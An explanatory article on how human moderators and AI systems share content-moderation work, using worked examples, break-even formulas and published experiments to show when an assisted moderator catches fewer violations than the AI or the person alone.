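# Human-AI teams in content moderation: when a moderator with AI does worse than either alone

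## How moderators and AI share the work

Content moderation is the work of finding violations, which are posts that break a platform's rules or the law, and deciding whether to leave them up, show them to fewer people or remove them. Large platforms divide this work between people and AI systems. Sometimes the AI acts alone, but often a moderator decides after the AI has flagged a post, scored it or explained in writing why it might break a rule. Pairing them is meant to let each catch what the other misses. Researchers who tested such pairs found that this can fail, and that the pair may catch fewer violations than the AI would alone, and sometimes fewer than the moderator would alone. How this can happen depends a good deal on the stage at which the AI's output reaches the moderator.

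### One video on Facebook

In May 2023, during a political crisis in Pakistan, a politician called in parliament for the hanging of public officials, including himself. A news outlet posted a video of the speech on Facebook, where people shared it about 20,000 times. Meta's automated systems flagged the video 45 times as a possible breach of the rules on violence and incitement, according to *Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025), a legal study of human involvement in moderation.

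Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes two pieces of software behind a flag of this kind. A model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate enforcement system acts on the prediction by deleting the post, demoting it or sending it to a person. Near-copies of material that Meta has already judged are easier to handle, since the software can remove the same image millions of times. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023), most removals happen automatically, often before any user has seen the post.

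When the software can't classify a post with confidence, the post goes into a review queue. Meta orders its queues by how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to be a violation. Users' reports also enter this process, though the software resolves some of them without a person. Each reviewer works through an individual queue. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, uncertain posts go to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, who can pass them to specialists.

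Two reviewers reached opposite conclusions about the Pakistani video. Specialists then decided that it broke no rule, and Meta referred the case to its Oversight Board, a semi-external body of experts that selects a small number of cases. The Board agreed with the specialists. The process for ordinary posts is shorter. A user whose post was removed files an appeal, and the platform reviews it again.

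Meta uses every decision its reviewers make to train its technology, so each decision about a post also serves as a label from which the next model learns. A reviewer who approves a mistaken flag would therefore add the software's error to its training data as a label confirmed by a human.

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) surveys what large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, now do along this route. They first help produce training data. LLMs write synthetic examples of new kinds of abuse and label raw posts in bulk, so that a smaller model can learn a new slur before people have labelled thousands of examples by hand. In one project on media bias, a related field, three LLMs voted on 48,330 labels, and models trained on the result did about as well as models trained on experts' labels. But LLM labels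 are also biased, because LLMs tuned to follow instructions tend to call too few posts abusive and those tuned on human feedback tend to call too many.

An LLM is too slow and expensive to check every post, so small models screen the stream and the LLM handles what they get wrong, such as sarcasm and coded language. LLMs also help reviewers by condensing long comment threads and video transcripts, pointing to the relevant rule and drafting the explanation that the user will read. When a user appeals, an LLM can record the objection in conversation and summarise it for a person. Auditors use LLMs to attack the system with trick inputs and to search past decisions for bias against particular groups.

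It is harder to tell how much of this platforms actually do. The survey comes from researchers at Google but rests mostly on research papers, and some of its evidence on helping reviewers comes from a trial of automated feedback on academic peer reviews rather than from content moderation. Press reports about Meta suggest rapid change. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, cites an Axios figure that AI already does half of the company's content review. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Meta wants AI to do more than 90% of the review workload for specific content formats by the end of 2026. The 90% refers to workload, not to staff as Hutchinson's headline has it. According to MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026), the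 company is sending LLMs requests that used to go to human reviewers.

### Four arrangements

People in the field call most of this "semi-automated" moderation. As Vargas Penagos points out, the term covers both moderators who decide freely and those who merely rubber-stamp the machine's decisions. Yu, Otto and colleagues, in *A Systematic Review of the Effects of AI-Assisted Moderation*, sort the experiments by how much autonomy the AI has, and complain that researchers' mismatched concepts make the results hard to compare. It helps to distinguish four arrangements, because mistakes spread differently in each.

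The AI can advise the moderator. An assisted moderator sees the post together with the AI's flag, label, score or explanation, and then decides. The outcome depends on how the moderator uses this advice, because they can reject a wrong flag or overrule a correct one.

The AI can also filter posts, so that moderators see only the ones it flags. They can save a harmless post from removal, but they can't catch a violation the filter missed unless a user complains. Reddit's volunteer moderators work partly like this, with a simple rule-based tool called Automoderator. Jhaver and colleagues, whose study Vargas Penagos cites, found that the tool can make moderation more efficient but also creates work, because the volunteers have to correct its errors and answer the people it has annoyed.

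Under escalation, the AI decides most posts itself and sends a person the ones it is unsure about. Meta gives bullying as an example, since a post's meaning may depend on how two people know each other. In a more cautious variant, called conditional delegation, people identify before launch the cases in which the model can be trusted, such as posts that contain a certain word, and the model then decides only those. Escalation doesn't catch mistakes the AI is confident about, because it never sends those posts to a moderator.

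Alternatively, the moderator and the AI can judge a post separately, without seeing each other's answers, and a fixed rule combines their decisions. A platform might remove a post if either one flags it, which catches more violations but also removes more harmless posts. Or it might require both to flag the post, which removes fewer harmless posts but misses more violations. The AI cannot sway the moderator under this arrangement, but a person has to review every post the rule covers, including the obvious ones.

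In real systems, these arrangements overlap. A reviewer whose queue comes from a filter knows before reading each post that the software flagged it. If the screen also shows the model's score, the reviewer is both working behind a filter and receiving advice.

### Measuring who catches what

To show that a pair does worse, researchers need a reference label for each post, which is the answer they treat as correct. For the Pakistani video, the label would presumably be the specialists' verdict of no violation, which would make the automated flags and one of the two reviewers wrong. Such a label is itself a human judgement. Kath and colleagues cite work in which annotators agreed only moderately on whether statements with implied rather than open abuse were harmful, so on such material a score partly measures agreement with whoever chose the labels.

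The example below uses invented results for 100 posts, 20 of which are violations according to the reference label. The share of violations in a set or stream of posts is called its prevalence, which here is 20%.

| Who decides | Violations caught (of 20) | Violations missed | Harmless posts judged violations (of 80) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator alone | 12 | 8 | 12 | 60% | 50% |
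| AI alone | 16 | 4 | 9 | 80% | 64% |
| Assisted moderator | 14 | 6 | 7 | 70% | 67% |

Recall is the share of all violations that are caught. The AI catches 16 of 20, so its recall is 80%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are violations. The AI flags 25 posts and is right about 16, so its precision is 64%. The AI and the assisted moderator each make 13 mistakes on the 100 posts, so a study that reported only overall accuracy would show no difference between them, even though the assisted moderator leaves two more violations online.

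Platforms' published detection figures need careful reading. Meta stated in 2023 that, for most types of violation, its technology finds more than 90% of the content the company acts on before anyone reports it. This figure doesn't measure recall, the share of all violations that the technology finds, because it leaves out violations that nobody noticed.

A study of a human-AI team needs all three rows of the table (moderators alone, the AI alone, and the two together), measured on the same posts. Without the AI's row, the team looks like a success, because moderators went from 12 catches to 14 with the AI's help. The platform's own records are a poor substitute for an experiment because, under escalation, the AI decides the posts that are easy for it and moderators get the rest, so their scores cover different posts. The answer key also has to come from people who did not see the AI's output,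 because the output can sway their judgments and inflate the AI's score.

An assisted moderator can do worse than the AI alone, the moderator alone, or both. In the table, the assisted moderator has lower recall than the AI but higher recall than the moderator alone. If the assisted moderator had caught only 11 violations, the result would be worse than both. If the strengths were reversed, with the moderator alone catching 16, the AI 12 and the assisted moderator 14, the team would do worse than the human but better than the AI. Platforms hope for complementarity, where the team beats both the human alone and the AI alone. With these numbers, that would take at least 17 catches.

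These outcomes call for different remedies. If the team does worse than the AI alone, there is reason to reconsider the moderator's role at that point in the process. If it does worse than the moderator alone, the decision to show the AI's output on the screen should be reconsidered.

### Why people stay in the process

One reason to keep a moderator even when the AI has better recall is that some decisions depend on context. A historical slur may be an attack when one person uses it and a form of self-empowerment when another does, so Meta sometimes gives its reviewers background on such words. The company has also described a screenshot of a false health story in which somebody had made the headline true by changing two small words. People see the difference quickly, but software that matches near-copies may well delete the corrected version along with the original.

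Language is a related difficulty, because models tend to perform worse on material unlike their training data. Meta wrote in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) that its newer systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, but covering a language does not mean moderating it well. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that unnamed Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the AI struggles with nuance, particularly outside English, and takes down posts it should leave alone. Meta disputes this and points to its own tests. Neither the anonymous accounts nor Meta's tests of its own systems can settle the matter.

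People are also needed to correct mistakes. When platforms had fewer moderators working during the COVID-19 pandemic and relied more on automation, wrongful removals and appeals both rose, according to a European Commission document that Vargas Penagos summarises. Even under its plan to put AI first, Meta has people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

Official bodies tend to cite accountability as the reason to keep a person involved in moderation. In its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, UNESCO says that an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility. Griffin and Stallman, two legal scholars whom Vargas Penagos discusses, find this reason less convincing, at least in the European Union, where the law already makes the platform answerable. They think improving the system and giving users explanations they can understand are better reasons to involve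 a person.

EU law does require human involvement at one stage, when users complain about a moderation decision. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge. Article 20(6), in the Council of the European Union's final 2022 text, requires platforms to decide these complaints under the "supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not "solely on the basis of automated ...". Small companies are mostly exempt.

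The rule applies only to complaints. A platform may still let software alone make the original decision, provided it tells the affected user about the automation. "Supervision" is also open to interpretation. Griffin and Stallman read the article as calling for knowledgeable staff who oversee and improve the system, rather than a large team of reviewers who reopen each case. The wording is stricter for copyright, where a separate directive makes decisions to block or remove uploads subject to human review.

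The general reporting duty in Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. It does not require them to report the accuracy of moderators who see the tools' output when making decisions.

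## When a moderator's decisions lower the AI's score

A moderator working with an AI can reject a correct flag, which loses a violation the AI had caught, or spot a violation the AI had missed. The pair catches fewer violations than the AI alone whenever the moderator loses more violations than they add. How many the moderator must add to avoid this depends heavily on how good the AI already is.

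### The break-even point

Let r be the AI's recall. Let k be the share of its correct flags that the moderator upholds, and c the share of its missed violations that the moderator catches anyway. The pair's catches are then the flagged violations that the moderator keeps, plus the unflagged ones that the moderator finds:

team recall = rk + (1 − r)c

The AI alone has recall r, so the team does worse than the AI when

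r(1 − k) > (1 − r)c

The left side is the share of all violations lost through wrong rejections, and the right side is the share gained through extra catches.

Suppose a moderator upholds 90% of the AI's correct flags. If the AI's recall is 70%, it flags 70 of every 100 violations, and the moderator wrongly dismisses 7 of them. To match the AI's recall, the moderator must find 7 of the 30 violations the AI missed, or 23%. If the AI's recall is 90%, the moderator wrongly dismisses 9 violations and must find 9 of the 10 the AI missed, or 90%. The table gives the share of the AI's misses that a moderator must catch at other values.

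| AI's recall | Moderator upholds 80% of correct flags | Upholds 90% | Upholds 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 70% | 47% | 23% | 12% |
| 80% | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| 90% | impossible | 90% | 45% |
| 95% | impossible | impossible | 95% |

The numbers rise steeply because a better AI gives the moderator more correct flags to wrongly reject and fewer missed violations to find. Once the AI's recall passes about 91%, a moderator who upholds 90% of its correct flags can't match that recall, even by finding every violation the AI missed.

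How hard those misses are to find depends on why the AI missed them. A moderator who knows a community's slang may easily recognise a coded insult that the AI let through. But if the AI missed posts that everybody finds difficult, c will be low however hard the moderator tries.

When the AI works as a filter, c is zero and team recall is rk, which cannot exceed r.

Finding k and c requires a post-by-post record, because different values can produce the same total. In the earlier invented example, the AI caught 16 of 20 violations and the assisted moderator caught 14. The moderator might have rejected two correct flags and found nothing new, or rejected six and found all four violations the AI missed. In the second case, the moderator can spot violations the AI can't and mainly needs a reason to accept its correct flags.

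### Worse than either alone

A mediocre moderator can lower a good AI's score. The pair can even do worse than either would alone if the AI's output changes how the moderator judges.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 violations, an AI flags 700, so its recall is 70%. A moderator working without the AI would catch 90% of those 700 and 70% of the 300 that the AI misses. That is 630 + 210 = 840 violations, or 84% recall. When the moderator sees the AI's output, they uphold 92% of the correct flags, up from 90%, but they mostly let unflagged posts pass and catch only 15% of the AI's misses. Together they catch 644 + 45 = 689 violations, so recall falls to 68.9%, slightly below the AI's 70%.

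The AI's help led to 14 more catches among the posts it flagged and 165 fewer among the posts it didn't flag. If the platform had instead collected the moderator's and the AI's judgements separately and acted whenever either found a violation, it would have caught 910 violating posts, but also removed more harmless ones.

A fixed formula for combining two judgements can also do worse than both, even when neither judge has influenced the other. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, considered judges whose probabilities are calibrated, so that of all the posts a judge rates 70% likely to be violations, 70% are. They proved that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a verdict will sometimes be less accurate than the less accurate judge, unless the rule essentially always follows the same judge. Because calibration describes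 each judge separately, it doesn't determine how many posts are violations among those the AI rates at 70% and the moderator at 40%. A rule that treats all those posts alike may therefore get most of them wrong.

The theorem doesn't show how often this happens in practice. It also allows a guarantee in one arrangement, where one judge steps in only to correct the other's "obvious" errors.

### Opportunity and risk

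The same calculation works for accuracy, which counts mistakes on harmless posts as well as missed violations. A team's accuracy is the AI's accuracy, plus the share of posts on which the human corrects it, minus the share on which the human wrongly overrides it. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) calculated these shares for an earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which participants made predictions about criminal defendants. The AI was right 67.4% of the time. Participants corrected it in 4.1% of cases and wrongly overrode it in 10.0%, so their accuracy with the AI was 61.5%.

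*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) names what a human-AI pair stands to gain and lose. The opportunity is the share of items on which the human is right and the AI is wrong, and the risk is the share on which the reverse is true. A perfect chooser, who picks the correct answer whenever either of them has it, would beat the AI by the opportunity and the human by the risk. Its lead over the better of the two would therefore equal the smaller of these shares.

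This potential gain depends on how much the moderator's errors overlap with the AI's. In the earlier example of 100 posts, the moderator alone made 20 mistakes and the AI made 13. If both were wrong on 5 of the posts, the opportunity is 8% and the risk is 15%, and a perfect chooser would reach 95% accuracy, 8 points above the AI. If both were wrong on 11, the opportunity falls to 2% and a perfect chooser would reach only 89%, even though the moderator and the AI are each as accurate as before.

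Shi and colleagues measure the overlap as excess joint error, which is how much more often the moderator and the AI are both wrong than if their mistakes were unrelated. Unrelated mistakes would coincide on 2.6% of these posts (20% of 13%), so the excess is 2.4 percentage points in the first case and 8.4 in the second.

They also calculate the human's accuracy separately for items the AI gets right and items it gets wrong. Assistance can raise accuracy on the items the AI gets right and lower it on the others, so the human corrects fewer of the AI's mistakes even though average accuracy holds steady or improves. This happened with the paid online raters whom Shi and colleagues studied on AI-safety tasks.

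### How much to rely on the AI

It is tempting to sum up a moderator's behaviour in one number, the share of AI outputs they follow. Schoeffer and colleagues show how little this number reveals. For yes-or-no decisions, they derive the lowest and highest accuracy a team can reach at each level of adherence. These are the results for an AI that is right 70% of the time:

| Share of AI outputs followed | Lowest possible accuracy | Expected accuracy if the person can't tell right outputs from wrong | Highest possible accuracy |
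|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| 40% | 10% | 46% | 70% |
| 70% | 40% | 58% | 100% |
| 90% | 60% | 66% | 80% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

When a person adheres to 70% of the outputs of an AI that is right 70% of the time, their accuracy can range from 40%, if they override only correct outputs, to 100%, if they override only wrong ones. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) had already described this kind of range in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, for an AI that is right two thirds of the time. Their figures for 90% adherence don't match the later formula, which gives 56.7% to 76.7%.

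A moderator who overrides the AI too often must do worse than the AI alone. This happens when adherence, the share of the AI's outputs that the moderator follows, is below twice the AI's accuracy minus 100%. That threshold is 40% for an AI that is right 70% of the time and 80% for one that is right 90% of the time. Above the threshold, the team can beat the AI, but only if the moderator overrides more wrong outputs than correct ones. A moderator who can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones never beats the AI on average, and does best by following it every time.

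People who choose at random which of an AI's outputs to override can still score higher than the AI by luck, which matters for small experiments. If the AI is right on seven of ten decisions and a person follows seven of its outputs at random and overrides the other three, the person scores higher about 18% of the time. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that the chance is about 31% when there are 100 decisions, the AI is 60% accurate and the person follows 95% of its outputs. A narrow win over the AI in a small study is therefore weak evidence that people spotted its mistakes.

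Researchers disagree about what should count as relying on the AI. If the moderator would have given the same answer without the AI, their agreement doesn't show reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts only cases in which the person's initial answer differs from the AI's. Overreliance means switching from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one, and underreliance means keeping a wrong answer when the AI is right.

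This method requires people to answer before and again after they see the AI's output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews 20 experiments that used this two-step procedure and only 4 that showed the task and the output together, which is how a moderator working with AI normally sees them. Schoeffer and colleagues also warn that the first answer can anchor the second, so the procedure may change how much people rely on the AI.

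In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to the usual method of classifying reliance by whether each AI output turned out to be right. When a team beats the human but not the AI, it would have scored higher by always following the AI, which suggests that it relied on the AI too little. Yet researchers often find that most of such a team's loss came from accepting wrong outputs, which that method counts as relying too much.

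Guo and colleagues instead measure how often the decision-maker sides with the AI when it disagrees with the human's own judgement, and compare that with how often an ideal decision-maker would. This ideal decision-maker sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right in such a case, and picks the more likely one. They call its score the rational benchmark. The rational baseline is the score from always following either the human or the AI, whichever is better overall. The difference between the benchmark and the baseline is the most that the pairing could add.

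Suppose a moderator and an AI disagree about 100 posts. Fifty contain slang, and the moderator is right about 35 of those. The AI is right about 45 of the other fifty. Always following the AI gives a baseline of 60 correct decisions. Following the moderator on slang and the AI elsewhere gives a benchmark of 80. If the moderator instead sides with the AI on 70 posts chosen without regard to slang, they can expect 54 correct decisions, which is 6 below the baseline and 26 below the benchmark.

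Guo and colleagues would split this shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from relying on the AI too often, and discrimination loss, which comes from siding with it on the wrong posts. An ideal decision-maker who had to side with the AI 70 times would still get 72 right, so reliance loss accounts for 8 of the 26 and discrimination loss for the other 18. In this example, telling the moderator to trust the AI less would lower the score further. If the moderator sided with it on only 50 posts, the ideal number, but still chose them without regard to slang, they could expect just 50 correct decisions.

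The distinction changed how Guo and colleagues interpreted some well-known experiments. Bansal and colleagues gave online crowdworkers AI help with the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The teams scored higher than either the people or the AI alone, but fell far short of the benchmark. Participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but this lowered their scores only a little, and most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and the AI was so much better at this than they were that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions. An experiment like that can show people lowering an AI's score, but it gives them hardly any chance to raise it.

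### When lower recall is worth it

A team that catches fewer violations than the AI may still be the better system. For example, an AI might screen 10,000 posts, 100 of them violations, with 90% recall while also flagging 2% of the harmless posts. It would catch 90 violations and wrongly flag 198 harmless posts, so its precision would be only 31%. If moderators then upheld 90% of the correct flags and cleared 80% of the wrong ones, the team would catch 81 violations and wrongly flag about 40 harmless posts, raising precision to 67%.

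| | AI alone | AI and moderators |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught (of 100) | 90 | 81 |
| Harmless posts removed (of 9,900) | 198 | about 40 |
| Recall | 90% | 81% |
| Precision | 31% | 67% |

The moderators leave up 9 more violations than the AI alone would and remove about 158 fewer harmless posts, or 17.6 fewer for each additional violation missed. If only these two kinds of error matter, the team does worse than the AI only when a missed violation does more than 17.6 times as much harm as a wrongful removal. A platform could well accept that tradeoff for mild insults but not for credible threats.

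Whether the team does worse than the AI also depends on how common violations are. If 2,000 of the 10,000 posts are violations and the error rates stay the same, the moderators' decisions lead to 180 more missed violations and 128 fewer wrongful removals than the AI alone. The team is then worse than the AI if a missed violation is more than about 0.7 times as bad as a wrongful removal. The results of an experiment with many violations in its sample can therefore be wrong for a live stream with few.

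Overall accuracy isn't enough to show whether the team or the AI does better here either. In the table above, the team makes about 59 mistakes and the AI makes 208, but software that flagged nothing would make only 100 while missing every violation.

For data this lopsided, Schoeffer and colleagues use the F-score, which combines precision and recall and can give recall extra weight. With equal weights, the AI scores 0.46 and the team 0.73. If recall counts twice as much as precision, the team still leads, by 0.78 to 0.65. If it counts four times as much, the AI scores slightly higher, by 0.81 to 0.80. The right weight depends on which mistakes matter more, and changing it can change whether the AI or the team scores higher.

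### A stricter threshold or a better eye

The moderators in this example raised precision, but that alone doesn't show that they are good at recognising violations. Anyone can remove fewer harmless posts by demanding stronger evidence before removing anything, and they will miss more violations as a result. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the ability to tell two kinds of thing apart from the threshold for choosing one answer over the other. With H for recall and F for the share of harmless posts judged to be violations, the two measures are

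discrimination (d′) = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A higher d′ means being better at telling violations from acceptable content, and a higher criterion means requiring stronger evidence before calling something a violation.

Recall can mislead without this separation. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that human observers caught 84.7% of the fakes and correctly accepted 85.7% of the real photographs. Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model from Anthropic, called most images fake, so it caught 96.2% of the fakes but accepted only 31.8% of the real photographs. This gives a d′ of about 2.1 for the people and 1.3 for the model. The newer Claude Fable 5 caught every fake but wrongly rejected 22.7% of the real photographs. It discriminates better than young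 adults do, but it still leans towards answering "fake".

Training can also shift either measure. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) describes a session in which analysts saw 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, so they might have just learned to answer "AI" more often. But their d′ rose by 0.36, and their threshold changed only slightly, by a statistically insignificant amount. This suggests they had become better at telling the images apart.

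*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that people who use AI advice judge both the case and whether the advice is sound. An assisted moderator therefore has a second threshold to set, for when to trust the AI. A moderator who starts to trust the AI more readily will uphold more of its correct flags but catch fewer of its misses. These changes can cancel out, leaving the team's overall score the same.

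The same test applies to the moderators who reviewed the 288 flagged posts. The AI's d′ is 3.34 and the team's is 3.53, so the moderators did add some discrimination, but they also used a much stricter threshold. Under the bell-curve model, making the AI itself stricter until its recall fell to 81% would have reduced the number of harmless posts it wrongly flagged from 198 to about 70. The moderators reduced it to about 40. They cleared 158 harmless posts, and the stricter setting would have avoided flagging nearly 130 of those without human review.

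## Experiments that compare moderators, AI and the two together

The broadest evidence on human-AI teams comes from outside content moderation. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on tasks as different as recognising skin cancer and spotting fake hotel reviews. On average, people working with an AI did better than people working without one, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Experiments on moderation are fewer and mostly small, and they often don't show whether a moderator with AI did better than the AI alone.

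### The average across 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues included an experiment only if it scored people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They left out simulations and studies that compared people with and without an AI but didn't score the AI alone. They searched three databases for work published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 5,126 papers, 74 of which met their criteria. Many experiments tested several versions of the AI or used several measures, so the 74 papers provided 370 comparisons. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as an assisted moderator does.

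Some of these experiments counted correct answers and others measured errors or rated quality. To put them on one scale, the researchers used a statistic called Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (team's average score − average score it is compared with) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. By convention, a g of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If moderators' accuracy on a task had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 would mean that the team scores 2.3 points lower than whatever it is compared with.

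That was the average result against the better of the human and the AI. The answer changes a good deal with the comparison:

| Team compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval | Difference if the standard deviation is 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 | 2.3 points lower |
| The AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 | 3 points higher, but possibly no difference |
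| The human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 | 6.4 points higher |
| The weaker of the two | 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 | 11.4 points higher |

On average, teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, but no worse than the AI, because the AI wasn't always the better one. People alone did better than the AI in 121 of the 370 comparisons, and in those cases teams tended to beat the AI by a wide margin. When the AI was better than people, teams usually did worse than the AI.

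In the last row, the average team did far better than its weaker member. Teams therefore can't usually do worse than either member alone, although an average doesn't show how often this happens.

Which row matters depends on what a platform is allowed to do. If it could let the AI decide alone, the team has to beat the AI to be worth its cost. Where the law requires a person, as EU law does for users' complaints, the AI alone isn't an option, so the comparison with unaided people is more useful. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about decisions in which a rare mistake can have very serious consequences. People may be worth keeping in those decisions even if they lower average accuracy, provided they prevent some of the worst errors.

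The improvement over unaided people is probably smaller than 0.64, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of publication bias in that comparison. Experiments in which the AI didn't help people may be missing from the journals. They found no such signs for the loss of 0.23, which persisted when they removed outliers or left out any single experiment.

Results can vary widely even when the average loss is small. In 315 of the comparisons, people chose between options or gave a number, and the researchers scored accuracy. In 175 of these, the team did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, and in 140 it did better. The team did worse than the AI alone in 150 and better in 165. Knowing only that a moderator is working with an AI is therefore little help in predicting whether the pair will beat the AI alone.

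The kind of task explains some of this variation. Vaccaro and colleagues separated decision tasks, in which people choose an answer or give a number, from creation tasks, in which they produce open-ended work such as a text or an image. On decision tasks, teams did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.27). On creation tasks, they did slightly better (g = 0.19), but only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creation tasks, and the gain could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

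Moderation consists mostly of decisions, the type of task that showed losses. Judging whether a post breaks a rule is a decision, while writing to the user to explain the removal is closer to creation. Losses were larger on tasks with only two possible answers, like "violation" and "no violation", where the average g was −0.53. That doesn't prove that the yes-or-no format causes the loss, because these tasks may differ from the others in other ways, such as how much better the AI alone was than people alone.

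### A loss that faded in later experiments

The loss comes from experiments published in 2020 and 2021. The average effect size (g) for the team, compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, was −0.56 in 2020, −0.47 in 2021, 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in the first half of 2023. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias*, a study of how well people check an AI's answers, that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction.

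Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may have become better at designing experiments in which people and AI complement each other. The mix of tasks could also have changed from year to year. The later averages are also uncertain. The interval for 2022 runs from −0.39 to 0.42, so it is consistent with either a moderate loss or a moderate gain.

The experiments stop in mid-2023, so they don't cover the language models that platforms have adopted since. Better models don't necessarily make better teams. The break-even calculation showed that a moderator who wrongly rejects one correct flag in ten finds it harder to match an AI as the AI's recall rises. But a model that can explain unfamiliar slang or point to the relevant rule might help moderators in ways a score alone couldn't. Only experiments with current systems can show which effect is larger.

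### Short of the AI, ahead of the human

One task in the meta-analysis is detecting fake reviews, a problem that review sites face. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera et al. (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge whether reviews of Chicago hotels came from real guests or from people who had never stayed there. Lai and Tan used the same task in the experiment described earlier. The crowdworkers were recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and each judged 30 reviews.

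Roughly 25 people judged the reviews alone. A second group of that size saw an AI's verdict on each review, and a third saw the verdict plus, for some reviews, a note on how accurate the AI was on reviews of that kind. The AI was a mock-up, so the researchers could decide in advance how often it would be wrong. It made 1 mistake on 20 ordinary reviews, 3 on 5 very short ones and 4 on 5 with more than three exclamation marks. Overall it was right on 22 of 30 reviews, or 73%, but the researchers told participants it was 90% accurate.

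According to Vaccaro and colleagues, the people working alone were right 55% of the time, little better than chance, and the people with the AI were right 69% of the time. That is 14 points above the people alone and 4 points below the AI alone. The 69% seems to be the score of the group that also saw the notes, since Cabrera et al. put that group's lead over the unaided group at 6 to 22 points, a range centered on 14. Seeing the AI's verdict without notes didn't raise people's accuracy by a statistically significant amount, and no group matched the AI. The exact size of the 4-point gap is uncertain because the groups were small.

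Participants could have used the notes to score much higher. One note put the AI's accuracy at only 20% for the review being judged, so with two possible answers, the best response was to choose the opposite of the AI's. A participant who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed it on the two kinds with notes would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%. Participants didn't do this, and they were not measurably more accurate than the other groups on the reviews with notes. Their improvement came from following the AI more often on ordinary reviews, where it was nearly always right. The notes reduced underreliance but did little to help people catch the AI's mistakes.

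Participants who had the notes improved with practice. Cabrera et al. fitted a straight line to that group's results and found that accuracy rose by about 0.6 percentage points with each review. If the group averaged 69%, the line would pass the AI's 73% after about 22 of the 30 reviews. This is weak evidence because the analysis was exploratory and the group was small. But the session took only about 15 minutes, and a test that short may overstate the loss for someone who does the work every day.

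In another task in the same experiment, participants identified birds, including two similar woodpeckers that the mock-up AI usually labelled wrongly. Those who saw only the AI's label did significantly worse on the woodpeckers than those who worked alone, but accuracy recovered when participants also saw a note about the AI's weakness. Across all the birds, accuracy was 81% for people alone, 73% for the AI and 90% for the two together. This team achieved complementarity even though its AI was exactly as accurate as the one that outscored the team on hotel reviews.

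Evidence on hate speech that compares moderators alone, AI alone and the two together comes from a very small test. In *LLM-C3MOD*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) studied moderators who judge posts from a culture they don't know, which happens because platforms have few native moderators for many languages. They gave three non-Korean participants 12 comments from a Korean dataset, seven of which Korean annotators had labelled offensive.

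The participants first judged the comments without help, then judged them again with notes by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that had searched the web for background. The notes explained names, sensitivities and jokes that a Korean reader would recognise, but didn't include a verdict. One comment in the wider project called for rooting out "pro-Japanese collaborators". Outsiders found it offensive, while Koreans read it as an ordinary reference to people who had served the colonial government.

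| Who judged the 12 comments | Accuracy without notes | Accuracy with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Three non-Korean participants | 22% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 92% |

The 22% is lower than guessing would give, probably because participants could answer "I don't know", which didn't count as correct. The notes helped them a lot, but they still scored below GPT-4o without notes. Three people each judged 12 comments, so the difference between 61% and 67% is only two judgements out of 36. When both sides have the notes, the gap grows to about 11 judgements (61% against 92%). Participants also had the advantage of seeing the comments twice.

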